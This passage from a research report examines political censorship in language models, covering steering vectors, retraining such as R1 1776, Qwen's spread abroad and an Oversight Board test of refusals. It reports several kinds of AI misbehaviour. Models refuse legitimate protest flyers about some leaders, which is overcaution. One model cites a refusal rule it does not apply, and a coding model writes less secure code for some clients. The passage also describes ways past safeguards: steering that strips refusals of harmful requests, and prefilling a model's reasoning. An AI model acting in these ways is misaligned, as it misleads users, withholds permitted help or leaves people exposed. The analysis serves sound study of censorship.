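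Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two refused prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5). Two answered prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's score, which measures how far it lies in the direction of refusal, is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The refused average scores 7 and the answered average scores 2. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above the midpoint, 4.5.

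A question about Tiananmen Square with the activation (4, 5) scores 6.4, so the model refuses it. With α = −4, the activation becomes (1.6, 1.8), the score falls to 2.4 and the model answers. Because *v* has length 1, steering changes every prompt's score by exactly α:

| Prompt | Activation | Score without steering | α = −4 | α = +1.5 | α = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen Square | (4, 5) | 6.4, refuses | 2.4, answers | 7.9, refuses | 10.4, refuses |
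| How to build a bomb | (5, 4) | 6.2, refuses | 2.2, answers | 7.7, refuses | 10.2, refuses |
| Britain's health service | (3, 2) | 3.4, answers | −0.6, answers | 4.9, refuses | 7.4, refuses |
| A soup recipe | (3, 1) | 2.6, answers | −1.4, answers | 4.1, answers | 6.6, refuses |

The push that makes a model answer the Tiananmen question also makes it give bomb instructions. In the other direction, a small push makes the model refuse a political question but still provide the recipe, while a large one makes it refuse everything. All of these effects occurred in real models.

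### Removing refusals from an 80-billion-weight model

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) of the company Multiverse Computing tested the method on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. They used 340 prompts about Chinese politics to measure censorship and 100 harmful requests, such as for help with fraud, to check that the model stayed safe.

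The definition of a refusal is unusually wide. The judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, also counted answers as refusals if they repeated official accounts, changed the subject or omitted information. By that measure, the unsteered model refused 92.35% of the China prompts.

When the researchers built the simple vector from the formula using prompts about China, refusals fell to 33.24%, but the model also began to answer some harmful requests. Adding mathematics, programming and everyday conversation to the prompts preserved safety better but left most of the political refusals in place.

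The researchers' refined vector gives more weight to prompts that the judge scored with confidence. It also accounts for how much the answered prompts differ from one another. In the two-number example, if the numbers varied independently among answered prompts, the first might have a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. Dividing each part of the difference by its variance would turn (3, 4) into (0.33, 4), or about (0.08, 1.00) when rescaled to length 1. Nearly all of the push would then fall on the second number, which is the more reliable sign of a refusal. The researchers applied this vector weakly to 16 layers, whereas they had applied the simple one more strongly to four.

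| Model and vector | China prompts refused | Harmful requests refused | Score on engineering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, no steering | 92.35% | 99% | 76.88% |
| 80B, simple vector from China prompts | 33.24% | 81% | 72.55% |
| 80B, simple vector from broader prompts | 58.82% | 92% | 74.72% |
| 80B, refined vector from broader prompts | 23.82% | 99% | 67.70% |
| 4B reasoning model, before and after the refined vector | 81.47%, then 34.71% | 98%, then 78% | 66.77%, then 66.15% |
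| 4B standard model, before and after the refined vector | 89.12%, then 32.65% | 99%, then 55% | 61.61%, then 61.20% |

In the best result, the large model lost about three quarters of its political refusals and kept its refusals of harmful requests. But its score on engineering questions fell by nine points, while its scores on school mathematics, programming and health hardly changed. Steering 16 layers may disturb technical reasoning more than steering four does, though the study does not isolate the cause.

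The two small models became much less safe after steering, with the standard 4B model refusing only 55 of the 100 harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, as in the two-number example, while a larger one represents political and safety refusals separately. That is plausible, but they tested only one large model, and it differs from the small ones in design as well as size.

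Steering cut the refusal rate to 23.82%, which may be too low. García-Ferrero and colleagues expected a good result to be between 30% and 40%, because some of the 340 prompts incite insurrection or could bring severe legal consequences. The steered model may therefore now answer some questions that they thought it should decline. The same judge model also helped build the vector and then measured its success, and the study counted refusals without checking whether the new answers were true.

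### Adding refusals with the same vector

García-Ferrero and colleagues then reversed the direction of the steering to make the large model refuse more often. Without steering, it refused 25% of a set of questions about world politics, including one asking whether Britain's National Health Service was "collapsing under its own weight". Weak steering raised this to nearly 50% and had little effect on 100 ordinary prompts. Stronger steering raised it to 72%, with a modest rise in refusals of ordinary prompts. When the researchers tried to make the model refuse all the political questions, it refused most ordinary prompts too and became largely unusable.

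The vector came largely from prompts about Chinese politics, but it also blocked questions about Britain and the European Union. Such broad blocking would suit a company that wants its shopping assistant to stay out of politics. A government that wanted to block questions about its own ruler but allow criticism of other countries' rulers would need a vector built from much more specific examples.

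In an earlier study, *Steering the CensorShip*, Hannah Cyberey and David Evans of the University of Virginia showed how blunt the method can be. They built vectors for eight open-weight models from harmful and harmless requests. Steering fully towards refusal raised the average probability of refusing a harmless instruction from 1% to 100% for Google's Gemma 2B and from 1% to 47% for Llama 2 7B. Steering fully the other way cut Gemma 2B's refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 2%, removing most of the model's safety training.

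Steering doesn't change the model's stored weights, so an operator can adjust the setting for each user. Cyberey and Evans imagine a service that refuses more for children and less for business customers. A provider could use the same technique to vary political restrictions by country while running a single model, and users would see only the answers, not the setting.

### Steering the reasoning as well as the answer

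Cyberey and Evans found a second vector in DeepSeek's official distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Like R1, these models sometimes leave their reasoning section blank before a political answer. The first thing a model writes in that section determines whether it will skip its reasoning, so the researchers could calculate the probability of a skip without judging the answer. They used that probability to build a vector for "thought suppression". Subtracting it made a 7-billion-weight model reason about subjects it had previously avoided, and the output showed that the model had learned a good deal about them. For example, it could list reasons why the Tiananmen Square killings are taboo in China, including government censorship.

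The same model's answers about Taiwanese independence changed with the strength of the steering. Without steering, it skipped its reasoning and repeated the One China principle. With a coefficient of −0.5, it reasoned normally and described the question as complex. At −1.5, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. It is not obvious which of these answers is the uncensored one. The model's knowledge was the same each time, and the person who set the strength largely decided which position it took. On a disputed question, steering can therefore replace one slant with another, and an operator who stops at an answer they like may believe they have only removed a restriction.

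### Removing censorship by retraining

The best-known attempt to remove censorship by training is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise them in several languages. Perplexity used the classifier to pick out 40,000 prompts, and trained R1 further on curated questions and answers. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity as saying that the prompts came from users who had given permission.

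That is about 130 prompts for each topic, more than the thirty that Naseh and colleagues needed for Taiwan, but not vastly more. The model was the expensive part because R1 has 671 billion weights, and Naseh and colleagues considered retraining a model of that size beyond an academic budget.

Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in the description published with R1 1776's weights. It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. Naseh and colleagues confirmed part of Perplexity's claim when they gave R1 1776 the questions that had triggered the original R1's restrictions and found no refusals or stock answers.

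Carefully constructed prompts can also get around R1's restrictions without changing the model. Naseh and colleagues used such prompts to get answers from the original R1, then asked two OpenAI models whether those answers or the modified version's were more factually accurate. Across 600 questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1's answer 58% of the time and o3 did so 62.5% of the time.

One question was about Qin Yongmin, a veteran dissident. R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. He was neither. His activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it. The original R1 got these points right. Someone who chose R1 1776 to avoid Chinese propaganda would have little reason to doubt the false version, because it makes Qin sound more important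 to the democracy movement.

These comparisons do not give an error rate for R1 1776, because the judges had to choose one answer from each pair even if both were accurate or both were wrong. Naseh and colleagues were also comparing Perplexity's model with their own method, and nobody checked all 600 pairs by hand. Still, the results suggest that training on 40,000 prompts removed the refusals more successfully than it taught the model Chinese history.

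### What happens inside a censored model

If a few examples can switch a restriction on, the model presumably already has most of the mechanism for it. Greg Frank, chief scientist of the company MACE AI, looked for that mechanism in two studies published in 2026.

The first, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), examined whether models recognise politically sensitive questions as a group. Frank trained a simple classifier on activations from five sensitive subjects, such as Tibet and Xinjiang, and tested it on a sixth. At its best layer, it was right between 94% and 100% of the time in each of eight models, including 99% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The study used only 48 prompts, but its results suggest that an American model can also tell sensitive Chinese subjects from others, so a censor would only have to train it how to respond to them. This makes it more likely that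 the Taiwan experiment would work outside the Qwen family.

A model can recognise a political subject without censoring it. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also recognised political prompts, but in English it refused none of them. Frank concludes that later training links recognising a subject to a certain way of responding, and leaves the underlying knowledge mostly intact. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this with their finding that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Tiananmen or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but occasionally answer correctly, which would be unlikely if the models lacked the facts.

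Frank then tried to remove the political direction from four models. Frank reports that this produced accurate answers in three of them (GLM-4-9B, a distilled DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini), but the number of accurate answers across the three rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, while evasive answers fell from six to four. Those models had refused few of the questions to begin with, so there was little censorship to remove.

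After the signal that marks topics as sensitive was removed, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but gave false accounts of history. It replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, and only one was accurate. Frank concludes that Qwen stores its knowledge of these events together with the sensitivity signal, so removing one damages the other.

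The strength of the intervention is another possible cause. Frank's formula subtracts α times the political part of an activation, so a value of 1 would remove that part exactly. Frank used values from 2 to 20, and refusals disappeared at 8. At 8, a score of 6.4 becomes −44.8, which reverses and enlarges the political part instead of removing it. The 96 answers combine several strengths, including some that made the model incoherent, so a lower strength might have done less damage. It might also have left the refusals in place, since most of them survived at 2.

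Steering vectors also do not carry over well between models or subjects. Qwen3-8B's political vector had almost no effect on GLM-4-9B, which refused five of 48 questions before the transfer and four after. Even within Qwen3-8B, a vector built from Tiananmen prompts eliminated refusals about Tiananmen, but one built from eight subjects only cut refusals across all eight from 23.6% to about 18%. Someone who wanted to remove all of a model's political censorship might need a separate vector for each subject, and would have to build new vectors for each new model.

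The second study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), traced the path from recognition to refusal inside Qwen3-8B. The model has 1,152 attention heads, small components that each draw information from particular earlier words. By layer 16, the model's activations mark a prompt as sensitive. One head in layer 17 then draws heavily on the sensitive word, and heads in later layers, especially 22 and 23, strengthen the signal for a refusal. When Frank switched off the layer-17 head and measured six of the later heads, five contributed less to refusal.

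That head is not an off switch, since it accounted for only about 1% of the difference that Frank was measuring. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the equivalent head left all 30 refusals unchanged, and disabling 26 heads across several layers still left 18 of the 30. García-Ferrero and colleagues likewise found that the refusal signal in their larger Qwen model was spread across many numbers, with the ten most important making up less than 2% of the vector. A restriction can therefore be quick to install and still have no single location where someone could cleanly remove it.

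In the first study, Frank's classifier recognised sensitive subjects perfectly in both the 4B and 9B versions of the newer Qwen 3.5, but neither version refused any of 16 provocative questions in Chinese. An AI judge gave their answers the highest possible score for following the Party's narrative, although the judge tended to see political evasion where human raters did not. A vector built from apologies would have nothing to remove in such a model. García-Ferrero's wider definition, which counts official accounts as refusals, might work better. But Frank did not try to edit Qwen 3.5, so it is unclear whether an edited version would give accurate answers or name the wrong battle, as Qwen3-8B did.

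### Cheap and fast, but imprecise

Most of these experiments would take modest effort for anyone who has the model's weights. Naseh and colleagues trained their model on about 5,000 examples, counting repeats. García-Ferrero and colleagues did no training, though they had to generate and judge about 26,000 answers to build their refined vector. A university department or a small company could do either. Only retraining R1 needed a large company's resources, mainly because R1 is so big.

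Controlling the result is much harder than switching censorship on or off. A censor who cares only about silence can accept a model that refuses too much. A company that needs to pass China's tests can't, because those tests also limit refusals of acceptable questions. The vector that blocked 72% of political questions would fail both requirements, since it let more than a quarter of them through and blocked some harmless ones. Training gives finer control, especially if someone writes the approved answers, but even the Taiwan restriction spread to other subjects.

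None of these methods for removing censorship guarantees that the new answers will be true. García-Ferrero and colleagues point out that steering can only bring out information already in the model. It cannot restore facts that a developer left out of the pretraining data or correct for state media included in it. A fall in refusals from 92% to 24% would not show whether the model now described the Tiananmen killings accurately or described Pearl Harbor instead, so a buyer of a "decensored" model has to check its facts as well as whether it answers.

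## Do open-weight releases carry the censorship to users abroad?

A company that downloads a Chinese model gets the restrictions trained into its weights but not the filters on the developer's servers. How much censorship reaches users abroad also depends on how widely the models spread and what changes other developers make to them first.

### How far Qwen has spread

In a report on open models published on 14 August 2026, Hugging Face counted 2,045 million downloads of Qwen in the first seven months of the year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The report, as quoted by Constellation Research, also put the number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day. By the end of November the number of derivatives had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging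 Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives the 3 billion as a six-month figure. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope. The cumulative reading is more plausible, because Ito and Takaguchi had already counted 444 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face by August 2025. Alibaba's derivative count may differ from Hugging Face's because they define derivatives differently. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) counted 113,000 models in the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen".

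Download counts don't show how many people use a model, partly because a software company's automated tests may fetch a fresh copy every time a programmer changes some code. Hugging Face recorded 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. That small model only converts text into numbers for search software and similar tools, so it can't give anyone a political answer. Totals also depend heavily on how downloads are counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years, and growth alone is unlikely to explain how one model reached about 70% of that total in seven months.

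Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. A bank might download a model once and use it to answer a million customers. TNW notes that Hugging Face's figures leave out private deployments, use through programming interfaces and copies downloaded from other sites.

The derivative count also requires careful interpretation, because many derivatives involve no retraining. Ito and Takaguchi list 631 derivatives of the most downloaded Qwen model of 2025, 115 of which were fine-tuned. The rest were compressed copies or merges, which combine the weights of several models. A compressed copy will usually keep the original's political behaviour, since nobody has tried to change it.

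Some users don't know that they are using a Chinese model. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that developers had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives the example of the American coding tool Cursor, whose Composer model is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese model.

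### What a download leaves behind, and what it keeps

Some of DeepSeek's filters stay on its servers. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) describes one that erased some of the chatbot's replies, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* describes one that returned the error "Content Exists Risk".

The restrictions that DeepSeek trained into R1 come with the download and cover many subjects. Naseh and colleagues drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects and had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions for each. R1 censored all 30 answers in 66 of the categories and more than 90% in another 20. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that ended in famine. The Chinese Communist Party has officially admitted mistakes in that campaign, which may be why R1 discussed it more freely.

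A score of 30 out of 30 doesn't prove that R1 never answers questions on a subject. If it censored 95% of them, it would still censor 30 in a row about one time in five. But 66 subjects had perfect scores, so there can be few on which R1 would often give a user a straight answer.

R1's censorship also varies by language. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their 10,030 English questions into three other languages, and R1 censored 99.6% of the answers in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English rate was 100% because they had kept only the questions that R1 censored in English. That selection may explain some of the drop in Korean and Farsi, since R1 might not censor the same question every time. But the same is true of the Chinese translations, and R1 censored nearly all of them, so it does seem less restricted in Korean and Farsi.

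SpeechMap, a public project that tests what models are willing to say, reported a similar pattern for the open-weight Qwen3 models in May 2025. According to anoni.net's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less thoroughly in English, and inconsistently in Finnish. Developers may put less effort into restricting languages that few of their domestic users speak.

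One result suggests that R1's restrictions do not go everywhere its weights go. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how far each model's answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed significantly, but those of a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not.

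Amazon may have changed something about how the model runs. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer 97.9% of their questions by starting its reasoning for it with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated where necessary. If a host's software always makes the model begin by reasoning, the model might therefore answer most of these questions without the host intending it. This is a guess, but either way a buyer should test the hosted version they plan to use rather than rely on results for the same model elsewhere.

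Newer Chinese models still produce a lot of official messaging when tested through outside hosts. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models about 36 countries and Taiwan through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to models on various companies' servers. The questions were about each country's own politics, society and foreign policy, and few mentioned China. The table shows how often Chinese official messaging replaced much or all of the answer on the ten most affected topics, excluding answers about Taiwan.

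| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

These rates describe what an OpenRouter customer would see, which may differ from how the original weights behave, because a host can add its own system prompt or run a modified version of the model. The same problem affects *InfoOps Bench* (2026), in which DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims but only 18% of those based on claims critical of China. Some of that drop could disappear for users who run their own copy of the model.

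*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights. Its experiments changed only the place named in a request, and Chinese models refused more often when the place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. The difference appeared even among open-weight models, although the researchers say they can't fully separate the effects of the weights from those of the service.

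### DeepSeek's other models

Naseh and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 and six smaller models the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. DeepSeek-V3 is an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, and DeepSeek distilled the six smaller models from R1.

| Model | Original base of the distilled model | Share of R1's censored questions that it also censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not distilled | 13.4% |
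| R1-Distill, 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B versions | Qwen | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| R1-Distill, 8B version | Llama | 0.25% |
| R1-Distill, 70B version | Llama | 0.15% |

V3 and R1 come from the same company and are the same size, so the difference between them shows that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how restricted a particular model is. But the table exaggerates the gap, because V3 would have looked worse if the questions had been chosen from those it refuses.

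In this study, R1's censorship barely transferred to its distilled models. Even the most affected one censored only about 30 of the 10,030 questions. Some later papers misread the study as evidence that the censorship does transfer, probably because of the Taiwan experiment, in which Naseh and colleagues deliberately added censored answers to a different model's training data. That experiment shows that distillation can transfer censorship if the training examples contain it. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, and apparently few of them contained R1's stock political answers.

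The distilled models may still be politically biased despite the low figures. Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and stock replies, so they could have missed fluent answers that paraphrased the official account. For example, the distilled model that Cyberey and Evans studied repeated the One China principle until they steered it.

### Japanese models built on Chinese ones

Japan provides the best evidence of what happens when companies abroad adapt a Chinese model. Ito and Takaguchi found 19 open-weight Japanese derivatives of Qwen and DeepSeek that six companies made between December 2023 and July 2025. Qwen appealed to these companies because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use.

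The researchers tested four of the derivatives alongside 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers meet the state's requirements. They searched the answers for phrases that signal refusal or hedging, such as "As an AI language model". The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions on average and the Llama models on 5.8%. The rates for the four Japanese derivatives were 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%.

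The four derivatives averaged 11.7%, but they varied widely. One behaved like a typical Chinese model, one refused or hedged on about one question in nine, and two never did. Ito and Takaguchi couldn't identify what made the difference, since all four developers had continued pretraining with Japanese text. The paper also doesn't name the derivatives, so readers can't compare each one with the exact model it came from. That matters because the Qwen models in the test ranged from 29.7% to 67%, and one Chinese model, Baichuan 7B, never refused.

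A model with a low score can also still reframe its answers to match Beijing's position. Asked about organising separatist activity in Taiwan, the derivative that scored 11% replied that this would violate the constitution of the People's Republic of China and that Taiwan was an inseparable part of the country. As translated, the answer contains none of the phrases in the researchers' list. On the other hand, many of the questions were requests for help with disinformation or subversion, which any cautious model might decline, and Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of them. The researchers also tested only in Chinese, while most customers of a Japanese model would write in Japanese.

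Builders who set out to reduce refusals may do better. Sakana AI set out to do this with Namazu. Describing Furuta's Xinjiang test, 陳 reports that Kimi denied the abuses but does not report the same of the Namazu model built on Kimi.

Some of the 19 derivatives are registered as "domestic base models" in projects organised by Japan's economy ministry and its research agency NEDO, a label that Ito and Takaguchi advise treating with caution. A bigger example followed when Rakuten (2026), a Japanese internet company, released Rakuten AI 3.0 as part of GENIAC, a programme that the same two bodies promote. Rakuten says the model has 671 billion weights, the same as DeepSeek-V3, and credits "the best from the open-source community". According to Coinlive, Rakuten didn't disclose which model it had started from, but users found the label "deepseek_v3" in a published file.

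KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) calls the model a rebrand. That may be unfair, because Rakuten says it added its own Japanese and English data. Nobody appears to have published a test of the model's political answers, so it is unclear whether it behaves like the two Japanese derivatives that never refused or the one that refused about a third of the time.

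### Who decides whether to check

The decision belongs to whoever adapts the model, and several developers may work on the model before it reaches a customer. A volunteer compresses Qwen to run on a laptop, a small firm fine-tunes the compressed copy, and a retailer buys the firm's chatbot. Each could test the model's political answers, but each might also assume that somebody else had done so or that nobody needed to. Hugging Face's spring report found that independent developers' share of downloads had risen from 17% to 39% and that these intermediaries now influence much of what ordinary users can run.

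Most builders choose a model for its price and ability. According to 凤凰网, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a web-page design test and cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Rakuten (2025) expected its new model to cut the cost of running AI in its own services by up to 90%. A company expecting such savings has little reason to pay someone to test whether its shopping assistant censors answers about Tiananmen Square. Removing the restrictions also costs money and can introduce errors, as it did in Perplexity's R1 1776. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that censorship has not put off customers abroad.

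Companies that do test outside models may not be checking for censorship. Rakuten says in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it accepts only models that meet its security requirements and that it filters out personal data and harmful information. Filtering out harmful information can't restore facts that a model has omitted.

For many products this neglect is harmless, because a tool that sorts invoices never has to generate text about Chinese politics. But it can be hard to predict which products are safe. When CEIAS asked Qwen 3.5 about Taiwan's national cuisine, the answer began with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Qwen was the least affected of the four models when asked in Mandarin about other countries, yet official messaging seriously affected 97.5% of its answers about Taiwan. A travel company that tested the model only on questions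 about France and Brazil could easily miss this.

Coding companies might also have reason to check, if a result from Hirundo holds up. Hirundo asked a Qwen coding model to write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that identified the client. According to anoni.net, attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group exposed private data to any user who logged in, compared with about a third for a neutral client. But Hirundo picked this task out of eleven because it showed the clearest gaps, so those gaps are more likely to be due to chance than its statistical tests suggest.

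### What outsiders can do with the weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads its restrictions but also makes them easier to study. Ablove and colleagues had to decrypt web traffic to find where Chinese chatbots were blocking answers, and they could still see only what the companies' servers sent. A researcher with the weights can run the model without any service around it, ask it thousands of questions and examine its internal activity. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* describes access to a model's internals as an important aid to auditing.

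*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models using a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe the internal activity of two models with a common set of patterns, or features. Researchers can then pick out the features that only one model has. In a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen3, the researchers found a feature they linked to alignment with the Chinese government. They then measured its effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as press freedom and Falun Gong. The method doesn't need a list of suspect topics, so it might reveal a restriction that nobody had thought to test for.

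Outsiders can also modify open-weight models, and the licences usually let them. Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026, 81% had one of two standard licences that allow anyone to modify the model and sell the result, according to 华尔街见闻. Only 29% of American models that size had those licences. Perplexity, Interpretic AI and Nous Research could therefore publish altered versions of Chinese models without asking permission. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same with a restricted ChatGPT for the UAE unless OpenAI released its weights.

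For people with the skill to use them, open weights are better than access to the same developer's app, because they come without the service's filters and their owners can test and retrain them. But most people use whatever model their employer, school or phone provides, so a corrected version on Hugging Face doesn't help them. Few corrected versions are likely to be widely used, since 85.6% of the models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads.

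The skills and money needed for this retraining are also unevenly spread. Ito and Takaguchi studied a rich country with several capable AI companies, and one of the four derivatives they tested still refused or hedged roughly as often as a typical Chinese model. They expect the risk to be greater in countries with less technical capacity. Alibaba already sells Qwen through its cloud business in Southeast Asia and Africa, where fewer companies may be able to afford retraining.

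## Do models built outside China also reflect state restrictions on speech?

A company that avoids Chinese models can still end up with one that refuses some requests to criticise China's government. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders around the world. Eight of the models were American and two came from DeepSeek. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the ten models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a country that punishes criticism of its rulers, and 14% when the target was elsewhere.

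### How the Oversight Board ran its test

The Oversight Board chose Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive countries because they have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Its permissive group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which either have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. In each place the researchers picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution such as the House of Lords or the Communist Party, and the government as a whole.

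The researchers wrote seven prompts for each target. Besides the flyer and the limerick, three prompts asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the leader, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. With five repetitions, this came to 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced an answer and the rest failed for technical reasons. The researchers sent the prompts in English from an Australian internet address. They used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the extra safety filters off, so the results apply to the models and not to the chatbot apps that companies build on them.

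Only the flyers and limericks showed a gap in refusals. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and they refused nearly all the requests about violence (94% for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones). So naming a restrictive country did not make the models more likely to refuse requests in general. For the flyers and limericks, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, after allowing for differences between models, countries and targets. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

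The models also differed greatly from one another. The table gives eight of the ten models' refusal rates for flyers and limericks. These rates include some reframed responses, because a flyer or limerick without any criticism counted as a refusal.

| Model | Developer | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
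| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two thirds of the requests about restrictive countries and more than 40% of the rest. DeepSeek's models don't account for the gap, since the averages without them would be about 34% and 16%.

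Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast show that developers can make a model that mocks the king of Thailand as readily as the king of England. They also refused the fewest requests to write about violence against leaders, at 72% and 73%, while every other model refused more than 90%. GPT-5.2 is a better example of even treatment, though it achieved this by refusing nearly a quarter of requests no matter whom they were about.

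Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust that the company doesn't control, and one of the ten models tested, Llama, was Meta's own. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and it hired an outside firm, Duco Advisors, to review the work. Llama's 30-point gap doesn't suggest favouritism. But *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) points out that the Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, which gives it another interest in the subject. The Board also warns that its findings may not hold for newer versions of the models, and Claude Opus 4.1 was already seven months old when the researchers tested it.

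### Citing Thai law to a user in Australia

When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the king of Thailand, it replied that it could not criticise him or violate lèse-majesté laws, which criminalise insulting a monarch. It mentioned such laws in almost all its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticising leaders could be illegal in some places, including China. The Oversight Board argues that demonstrators in Brisbane might therefore get less help with a protest against China or Saudi Arabia, even though such protests are legal in Australia.

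The test doesn't quite establish that. Nothing in the prompts indicated that the user was in Australia, and the flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, such as Thailand. A model could reasonably infer that the user planned to hand out flyers there. Asking for a flyer for a march in Brisbane might have produced fewer refusals.

The results for named leaders are harder to excuse. This table shows how many times out of five each model refused to write a flyer about them:

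| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not reported | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
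| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one refusal about Erdogan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described its rule as covering "any political figure, regardless of country". It then wrote every flyer about Trump and King Charles. A user who asked only about Erdogan would probably believe the rule applied to everyone. The Oversight Board stresses that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused.

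The Board's explanation that restrictive laws lead to refusals doesn't fit Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively. These models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject because so much writing about it concerns the dispute with China.

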